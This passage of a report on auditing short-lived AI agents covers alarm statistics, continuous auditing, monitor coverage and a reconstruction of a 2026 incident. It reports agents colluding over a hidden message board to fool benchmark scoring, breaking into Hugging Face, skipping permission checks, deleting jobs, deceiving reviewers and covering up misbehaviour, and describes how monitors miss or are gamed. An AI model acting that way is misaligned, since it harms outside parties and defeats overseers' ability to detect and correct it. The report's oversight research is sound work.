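Suppose a firm checks 200 such measures every hour, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That gives 200 × 24 × 0.001 = 4.8 false alarms a day, or more than 400 a quarter. If each alarm stopped deletion for 14 days, about 67 stops would be in effect at any time, and the firm might rarely be able to delete anything. Its staff would probably also start to ignore the alarms.

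Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common method that compares recent results with a baseline after every new result, without adjusting for the repeated comparisons. When nothing had changed, the method raised false alarms in 75% of sequences in one dataset and 67% in the other. Some of its apparent detections were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

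A better method for small, lasting changes is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. Suppose the firm's safety check normally blocks about 100 tool calls a day, with a standard deviation of 10. Each day the firm takes the number of blocked calls, subtracts 105 and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the firm resets it to zero. In symbols, if *x* is the day's count, the new total is:

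*S*<sub>today</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>yesterday</sub> + *x* − 105)

The extra five calls act as a margin, so the total tends to fall back to zero in normal times. The firm starts a review when the total exceeds a threshold, here 50. After a change of model, a week might look like this.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 112 | 104 | 118 | 109 | 121 | 115 | 108 |
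| Running total | 7 | 6 | 19 | 23 | 39 | 49 | 52 |

None of these days looks alarming alone, but the total passes 50 on the seventh.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies such methods to errors in a model's text, measures this trade-off by the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed and the average delay between a real change and the alarm. If the daily counts roughly follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these figures for the firm.

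| Threshold | Time to a false alarm, one measure | Time to a false alarm, 200 similar measures | Delay after a rise from 100 to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 340 days | 1.7 days | 8 days |
| 50 | 940 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 80 | 19,000 days | 96 days | 16 days |

With 200 measures, a threshold of 80 gives about one false alarm a quarter, which seems reasonable. But the firm would take 16 days to notice the rise, and it would start about 160,000 agents in that time. The delay is part of *D*, so if the firm keeps transcripts for seven days, those from just after the change would be gone before the alarm.

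A simple limit on each day's count would detect a small rise much more slowly than CUSUM. To match the false-alarm rate of a CUSUM threshold of 50, the limit would have to be about 131 blocked calls, and it would take about seven weeks on average to detect a rise to 110. But it would usually catch a jump to 140 on the first day, while CUSUM would take about two days. The firm could use both, as long as it counted the false alarms from each.

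CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of ever raising one, however often the firm checks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, the point at which the firm raises the alarm. In *Who Drifted*, a test of this kind raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged sequences. It caught 97% of the changes in one dataset and between 83% and 100% in the other, depending on the type of change.

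This guarantee holds only if the baseline is right. In one experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a smaller model replaced the one in use. Setting the system up again with fresh data kept its miss rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target, while reusing the old model's scores let it rise to 15.4%. When the model changes, the firm should therefore review the change and then measure a new baseline. Without that review, it could accept a new fault as normal.

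Even a well-set alarm doesn't identify what caused a shift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes: new kinds of request, different users, changes in the documents a system retrieves, model updates and attacks. More blocked calls could mean that the agents have become less reliable or that the firm has tightened its rules.

### What triggers miss, and who controls them

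The main objection to triggered audits is that they catch only events that someone thought to define as triggers. The wholesaler's agent finished normally, with no errors, and didn't use an unusual number of sub-agents. If nobody had set a trigger for changes to bank details, the first sign of trouble would have been the supplier's call.

The operator may also control the triggers. It could raise a threshold, classify a serious incident as minor, or divide a large change into several, each too small to require a review. If it updated the baseline every month, a slow rise in violations might never set off an alarm. An operator could do some of this without intending to deceive, for instance because its engineers were tired of false alarms.

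Agents may also interfere with audit triggers. An October 2026 post in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argues that companies should protect the tools they use to observe these systems as critical security infrastructure. Later that month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents in three weeks of testing. A trigger that relies on such monitoring can fail without anyone noticing.

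The auditor can reduce the operator's control by receiving alarms directly and keeping a copy of the thresholds. Any change to a threshold should also trigger an audit. The auditor could also start a harmless test agent that attempts a forbidden action, then check whether the alarm sounds and deletion stops.

None of this helps with violations nobody has foreseen, so the auditor should also read some runs at random. Suppose the auditor at the firm with 900,000 runs reads a random sample of 3,000 that set off no alarm and finds three violations. That would suggest that the triggers were missing roughly 900, and the three transcripts would help the auditor design better triggers.

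Reports from outside the operator's systems can reveal violations that both the triggers and the random sample miss. The supplier knew that its money hadn't arrived, whatever the wholesaler's dashboard showed. To detect withheld information, Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs, along with protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. They also think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. This combination is stronger than triggers alone because an operator would have to hide a violation from its own staff and the people it harmed, as well as avoid setting off the alarms.

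### METR's proposal for investigations after incidents

In July 2026 METR proposed a procedure for incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users. As The Decoder reports, companies would record all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

Investigators would try to establish what happened, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would ask whether agent instances tried to deceive people, colluded, or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the company's planned remedy would address it.

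This kind of investigation goes well beyond checking whether an agent broke a rule, and it requires much more access. Investigators would need complete transcripts or the environments the agents ran in, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved. They would also search the training data for similar incidents. To investigate further, they could remove parts of that data, retrain the model, and test how it behaved.

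A deletion stop for a serious incident would therefore have to cover models, test environments and training data as well as logs. The model is especially important to preserve because providers retire models within months. Facchini notes that Anthropic promises in its documentation to preserve model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, for as long as the company exists. A customer such as the wholesaler can't itself preserve a provider's model.

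METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If each investigation took two months, one team would need more than seven years to investigate them all. Companies would have to choose which incidents were serious enough to investigate, and they would have an interest in choosing few.

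The proposal does not let outsiders begin an investigation if a company refuses. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams in September 2026 argued that the United States needs a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Such a body could investigate without the company's consent, but it would still depend on deletion having stopped early enough to preserve the records.

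## Continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, independent checks run on every record as it arrives, so auditors don't have to wait for a complaint or an alarm. Such a check could have found the unapproved change to the supplier's bank details within minutes on 18 August, 23 days before the supplier called.

Continuous auditing began in accounting. Once companies kept their accounts in databases, auditors faced far more transactions than they could read in an annual visit. In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, Groomer and Murthy (1989) proposed building audit modules into the database software to capture unusual transactions as they happened. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described a system at AT&T that compared the company's data with expected values and alerted auditors to discrepancies. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied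 the idea to AI in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*. Gomez and colleagues cite that paper's argument that continuous methods can keep pace with a changing AI system, and its warning of an "infinite regress", because automated audit tools need oversight too.

### Who controls the checks

Suppose a program compares every change of bank details with the wholesaler's list of approvals. If the finance department runs the program, sets its rules and receives its alerts, this is continuous monitoring by management. The same program becomes continuous auditing if an independent auditor decides what it checks, receives the alerts directly and has to agree to any change to the program.

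As with triggers, whoever controls the thresholds can suppress inconvenient alerts. An auditor can still use the operator's monitoring to save money, but should test it independently.

The auditor shouldn't take over the operator's job either. If the auditor's program blocked unapproved payments, the wholesaler would come to depend on it, and the auditor would be reviewing their own work. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar concern about technical staff who become internal auditors and then audit controls they recently helped design. It is safer if the auditor's program reports problems and preserves records, and the operator does the blocking.

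Gomez and colleagues think continuous auditing best suits the systems around a model, such as access controls and logging, along with some technical signals from the model itself. These can change quickly, and they leave records that software can check. At the wholesaler, the auditor could continuously check that every instance has a registry entry, that no credential still works after its instance is retired, and that every change of bank details has an approval. The auditor would need interviews, perhaps once a year, to judge whether the head of accounts would stop a profitable but unsafe deployment.

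### A design for short-lived agents

To audit continuously, the auditor needs a live feed of the agents' records. Suppose the wholesaler's launcher and recorders copy every entry to a server that the auditor controls. The auditor receives the invoice agent's registry entry at 14:02 and has the full transcript soon after 14:12. The wholesaler's retention period then matters much less, because the auditor already has a copy.

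A broken feed can look the same as a period with no new instances, so the launcher should also send a count of new instances every few minutes, even when the count is zero. Anthropic had a long failure of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own document, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A harmless daily test message designed to trigger the filters could have exposed the failure on the first day.

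Next, software applies fixed rules to every instance. At 14:10 the payment system logs an agent's change to an account. The software checks for a person's approval of that exact account number, finds none and alerts the auditor before the wholesaler has paid anything. These checks are consistent and take little compute, but they need the right data fields and find only violations that someone has described in advance.

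Some rules have to cover several runs. For example, the software has to add up payments across a family of agents to catch sub-agents that split a large payment. Anthropic gives a similar reason for moving towards 30-day data retention on its most capable models. According to the blogger's commentary, the company caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests.

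A language model then reads transcripts for problems that fixed rules would miss, such as an agent that reworded a request until a safety check let it through. The model needs the transcript, the agent's instructions and the company's rules, because the agent's output alone may show that it deleted a file but not whether the user asked it to. The model should cite the transcript entries behind each finding so that a person can check the finding.

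The reviewer can overlook things, and the transcript can mislead it. For example, the forged email might include a claim that the finance director has approved the new account. The reviewer should therefore have no tools, so that if someone manipulates it, the worst it can do is give a wrong verdict.

People read the transcripts that the model or the rules flag, plus a random sample of unflagged ones. Ideally they don't know which were flagged, since reviewers who expect false alarms tend to find them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated flags on training environments (the practice tasks a model learns from) as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer. Reviewers of agent transcripts could easily make the same mistake.

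The auditor also plants violations to test the whole process, from the arrival of the record to a person's response. Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, because the auditor can plant only what they have thought of. Planted violations also let the auditor measure whether the tools work without adding another layer of tools to check them, which would itself need checking.

Finally, the results go to someone outside the team that runs the agents, such as the board's audit committee. If they go only to that team, a warning may never reach anyone able to act on it. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one internal team saw signs of forbidden agent activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant those signs were.

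### Nine real alerts in a thousand

Suppose a company runs a million agent instances a day, and ten of them do something seriously wrong. A model reads every transcript, catches 90% of the bad instances and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

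Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, although the reviewer is right about 99.9% of the good runs. The reason is that good runs outnumber bad ones by 100,000 to one. In general, if a share *b* of runs are bad, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is:

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Cutting *f* to 0.01% would leave about 109 alerts, 9 of them still real. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one more real alert to the original thousand, so the company would gain more from reducing false alarms.

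At ten minutes per transcript, 1,009 alerts take 168 hours to read, or a day's work for 21 people. The auditor could have another model check the alerts before they reach people. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, people would receive about 18 alerts a day, eight of them real. Reading them would take three hours, but the two models together would miss two bad runs a day instead of one.

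The number of false alarms also depends on what the reviewer judges. If it judges every tool call separately, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and 100 calls per run, it will wrongly flag about 9.5% of good runs, leaving the company with 95,000 runs to investigate each day.

The bad run that the model misses each day will probably stay hidden. If people also read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts a day, they have about a 0.1% chance of finding that day's missed run, and about a 31% chance of finding at least one of the 365 missed runs over a year.

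False alarms also create work for the people who build and run the agents. Gomez and colleagues expect continuous auditing to reduce the burden on staff, because software can supply evidence without repeated requests for logs and reports. Someone still has to explain the alerts, however. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each of a thousand false alarms, the company may prefer an annual audit. Anthropic had a similar backlog in spring 2026, when its teams produced new training environments faster than it could check them. The company froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems.

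It therefore makes sense to reserve urgent responses for a few kinds of alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind one of its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company with a thousand false alarms a day couldn't apply that rule to all of them. If only 1% counted as severe, staff would have to handle about ten a day.

### What it costs to read everything

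At an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens, reviewing a run with a 100,000-token transcript costs five cents. A million such runs a day total 100 billion tokens and cost $50,000 to review. Model prices vary widely and change often, and each $1 increase in the price per million tokens adds $100,000 to the daily cost.

| Price per million tokens | One run | 10,000 runs a day | A million runs a day |
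|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $100 | $10,000 |
| $0.50 | $0.05 | $500 | $50,000 |
| $5.00 | $0.50 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The reviewer also has to write a verdict, and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. A 500-token verdict at five times the input price would add only 2.5% to the cost.

The firm with 10,000 runs a day can easily afford to have a model read every transcript. At $0.05 per transcript, a quarter's 900,000 transcripts would cost $45,000, whereas one person would need about 75 years to read them. At a million runs a day, the same price comes to about $18 million a year, excluding engineers, other staff and secure storage.

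The cost of the review is easier to judge as a share of the cost of the run. An agent usually sends its growing transcript each time it calls its model. If it makes 50 calls and the transcript ends at 100,000 tokens, the model will have processed about 2.5 million tokens, and reading the transcript once more with the same model adds about 4%. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If they charged a tenth of the normal price for it, the run would cost less and the review would add up to 29%. A reviewer model at a tenth of the agent's price would add less than 3%, though it might miss more.

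An auditor with less money can apply fixed rules to every run and have the model read only some of them. Suppose 20,000 of the million runs can move money or change permissions. Having the model read all of those and a random 1% of the rest would cost about $1,490 a day at the $0.50 price, but nearly all bad runs outside those 20,000 would go unread.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's faults

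Developers often use their own models to review their own agents. Anthropic's offline monitors, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. A reviewer built much like the agent might accept the agent's bad reasoning.

In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a security evaluation. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar, the model correctly recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A reviewer with the same tendency might read that reasoning and also conclude that nothing real was at stake.

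A second reviewer is much less useful if it shares the first reviewer's blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad runs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad runs will get past both. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% will. The auditor can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted bad runs and counting how many both miss.

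Some evidence suggests that a developer's model can catch the developer's own agents. OpenAI found that the monitors it was using by late August would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the review using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch something new. One advantage a reviewer has over the agent is that it gains nothing from finishing the agent's task.

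A model from another developer is less likely to miss the same problems as the agent. The operator might refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the auditor could run an openly available model on a secure server. Fixed rules provide a further check, because arguments in a transcript can't affect whether a rule detects a missing approval.

The reviewer can also lose its value if a developer penalises agents in training each time it flags them, because they may learn to avoid the flag and keep the behaviour. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from gaming, so the operator's training team probably shouldn't have the auditor's exact instructions or planted cases.

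Continuous auditing is still necessary when a model has been tested thoroughly before release. In its assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

### What the laboratories cover

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as relayed in the blogger's commentary. They cover automated, after-the-fact reviews of internal traffic. The last column assumes that the software samples each action independently.

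| Internal traffic | What the reviewer reads | Share reviewed | Chance of reading at least one of ten harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | 100% | 100% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 94% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 40% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 2% |
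| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

Even when a harmful action is in the sample, the reviewer has to recognise it. According to the commentary, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic also acknowledged that its monitoring didn't cover all agent use and could be disabled in simple ways.

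In one case from the Risk Report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other computing jobs. The monitoring didn't cover those agents, so staff learned of the problem from the deletion. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

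Evaluations were another gap. In the runs behind the July incidents, the models had internet access by mistake. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, puts the number of such runs at 141,006, with three incidents among them. That is about 21 per million, so a rate of ten bad runs per million is plausible, at least for security tests with safeguards off. According to Casar's letter, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

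Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended, although it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. If it had randomly sampled 5% of transcripts and each of the three incidents had involved one transcript, the sample would have had an 86% chance of missing all three.

Monitoring coverage has since grown. Anthropic had listed wider internal monitoring as an aim in its April risk update, and on 31 August it reported that its offline monitoring covered most other forms of internal agent use. For evaluations, it also built a classifier that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The September account fits this trend, but it covers only Anthropic's most-used agent platform, where a monitor checks every action before it runs.

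OpenAI had a similar gap. Before July, it monitored many of its largest training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they are trained or evaluated with tools. For the more capable Astra class, the requirement covers all use with tools.

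The delay in these systems ranges from almost nothing, when a monitor blocks an action before it runs, to months, when nobody reads the transcript until another company has an accident. The overall shares, "most" and "a significant majority", are too vague for an auditor to calculate how many instances went unread. All of these figures describe the companies' own monitoring.

### Evaluators inside the company

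Outside reviewers have often worked from whatever a company chose to give them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on public evidence and an unpublished supplement from Anthropic, which included an internal review of the company's February report and some monitoring results. A reviewer in this position can judge the company's argument but can't pick a past agent and read its transcript. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so.

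An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

METR's recent work suggests what embedded evaluators could find. One of its employees spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had repaired by August. METR's pilot assessment at Anthropic and the later test of OpenAI's monitoring also found weaknesses. An embedded evaluator could repeat such tests after each repair or model change, instead of leaving when the project ends.

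To audit continuously, an outside evaluator working on site would need a live feed that the company can't filter, the freedom to plant test cases without warning, and a way to report problems to the board or a regulator. Without these, the evaluator might get only slightly earlier access than other outsiders to what the company chooses to show on its own dashboard.

Long stays also make it harder for evaluators to remain independent. An evaluator who spends two years beside the monitoring team may start to excuse its mistakes, or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between audit and industry, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want researchers to explore ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

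Gomez and colleagues see a place for both in-house and outside auditors. An in-house auditor can read the most sensitive transcripts without sending them outside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Under a mixed arrangement, in-house auditors could run the feed and the rule checks every day, while an outside evaluator chose the random transcripts and planted the test cases. The company's managers would then not control which runs the evaluator read, and the most sensitive data could stay on site.

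## Reconstructing agents that had ended: the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of the agents found they could leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, many of them about how to fool the benchmark's scoring. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked, and broke into its production systems. Roughly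 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They arrived at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July. By then OpenAI had blocked the benchmark and shut down the research model, so a snapshot review that day would have found none of the attackers. The investigators could learn about the agents only from records and the staff who had handled them.

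### Five warnings

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several warnings that came before the outside investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Traced the scan to ExploitGym but let the run continue |
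| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over the package server, which had failed the night before | Rebuilt the server, closed the flaw and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face; many of them stopped at once on 12 July | No alert listed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether it affected OpenAI's data |
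| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping ExploitGym within six hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The late-May warning is hard to assess, because OpenAI doesn't explain whether the team told anyone else.

On 27 June, the staff who responded to the alert worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents had gained administrator access to the server only the day before, and they went on using it until 4 July. A review of the run's transcripts on 27 June might have revealed this access within a day.

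The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it addressed a server break-in rather than the agents' conduct. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and reported the flaw to the server's developer. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although their colleagues had identified it eight days earlier. Fixing the flaw did little to change what the agents were inclined to do. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and were exchanging messages by a new method that afternoon.

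After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its data. The alert on 19 July came from a different break-in, in which agents had entered OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role while investigating the other break-in, eight days after many of those agents had stopped.

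People at OpenAI saw warning signs before the attack. They noticed agents communicating across runs in May and again in June, but neither sighting led to a review of the agents' messages. Under the procedure METR proposed in July, the company would at least have recorded the June case as a separate incident.

### Three visits and three sets of transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a copy of the main board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The full copy arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

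OpenAI had found these about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set, but said they could continue without it if they described the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose to continue without it because assembling everything would have taken much longer.

On the second visit, from 5 to 6 August, the investigators tested how much of the activity the selection contained. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for three of them. The 95% interval for that share is about 4% to 48%, which suggested that most of the attack was missing. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the transcripts for six of the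 15, which widens the possible range to between 16% and 68% and leaves open whether most of the attack was missing. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This second set contained every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, for the two models involved, that included the address of the main message board. The two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' reasoning.

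The larger set of transcripts corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the extra transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, apparently all small-scale tests, which the investigators discovered only on the third visit.

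If OpenAI had allowed only one visit, the published account would have relied on less than a third of the relevant activity, chosen by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the question, and the sample of 100 messages was useful because it gave both sides a figure to debate. But an auditor shouldn't have to depend on the company's invitation, and it would be better to agree beforehand that a poor result on a coverage check entitles the auditor to more records.

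The company also set the dates in scope, excluded its own response to the incident from the inquiry, and could remove non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except in cases they mark, the removals didn't affect their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their judgments about drafting and redaction.

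### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the coverage check with a new random sample. They drew 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. They then had an AI agent search all the transcripts for each message's author and the action that posted it. As in a registry check, the sample came from outside the records being tested.

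| Result | Messages out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Found the author's transcript and the action | 93 | 86% to 97% |
| Found the author's transcript, with or without the action | 99 | 94.6% to almost 100% |
| Found neither | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

The intervals are exact binomial intervals, calculated here from the published counts. In six cases the AI agent identified the likely author but not the action. Some of these messages appeared after the author's transcript broke off. Others came from periods lost in a *container reset*, which returned an agent's environment to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its record. The breakdown of these cases adds up to seven instead of six, so one message may be counted twice. Moving one message between the first two rows would barely change the intervals.

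Wijk and colleagues conclude from these results that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of it. The first claim is reasonable as a best estimate, although a sample of this size can't quite rule out 94.6%. The second matters more for an audit. The board held about 63,000 messages other than files, so if 7% of the actions are missing from the transcripts, the investigators could read about 4,400 messages but not see the agents posting them.

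A separate estimate suggests that resets erased 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after they found the board. This fits the sample, in which resets accounted for two of the 100 messages.

The check measures coverage of messages, so it is a weak test for missing agents that posted rarely. Suppose the set lacked 50 agents that had each posted five messages. Those 250 messages would be about 0.4% of the total, and a sample of 100 messages would have a 67% chance of including none of them. An agent that read the board but never posted couldn't appear in the sample.

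### What the search could not find

The text search and the coverage check both start from the main message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board would therefore be missing from the 1,196 transcripts, and no sample of messages could reveal it. Capture-recapture estimates can be too low for the same reason. The figures of 1,200 and 700 count only agents that used the board, so the number that misbehaved could be higher.

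Agents also used an earlier board, which they had started elsewhere on the package server about five hours before the main one, and shared some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the server in that period. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they knew but didn't check it carefully. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages, though some of these may date from after the attack.

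The search could also miss an agent that did use the board, if its only mention of the address was in a part of the transcript lost to a reset. The sizes of the two sets also suggest that the search had limits. OpenAI's first search selected about 285 transcripts and the board search selected 1,196, but the combined set had only about 1,300, so roughly 180 must have been in both. That leaves about 100 that only the first search had selected. Some of these may have been false alarms, but OpenAI had selected them for signs of the intrusion, and an investigator relying only on the board search would have had no reason to open them.

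The copy of the board had a similar limitation. The full dump contained about 20 million files and directories, and the investigators worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with a prefix that agents used for messages. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest, and they saw nothing there that looked like deliberate communication.

A random sample of the transcripts that didn't match the search would also have been useful. Tens of thousands of agents were launched, so even if 300 sampled transcripts were all clean, there could still be a few hundred attackers among the rest. The investigators would probably have wanted a sample of 3,000. OpenAI reports that it has since searched millions of past runs for misconduct, which may well cover this gap, but the company ran those searches itself.

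### Reading transcripts of several million tokens

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens, so three investigators couldn't have read even one that long in full in six days. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol instead. The work used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or around $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

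The investigators ran twelve searches across the whole set, each for one kind of conduct, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote up the findings. The investigators read selected passages to check the results.

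This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The summaries could also understate the attacking agents' misconduct. One attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second one suggested that the first had been too harsh.

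GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of reviewer because it had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They had good practical reasons to use it, since it was available on OpenAI's premises with very high limits. If a model from another developer had re-read a few dozen randomly chosen transcripts, they would have had some idea of how many errors came from the choice of reviewer.

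Even with this help, the investigators had little time to read the results of the searches on large joint projects, team structures and evading security checks. For evading security checks, they relied instead on examples from the smaller set of 285 transcripts. An audit can miss a finding even when its records are complete and a model has processed all of them, if nobody reads the results.

### Working out when things happened

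OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and the company said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They spaced the actions between each pair of known times evenly.

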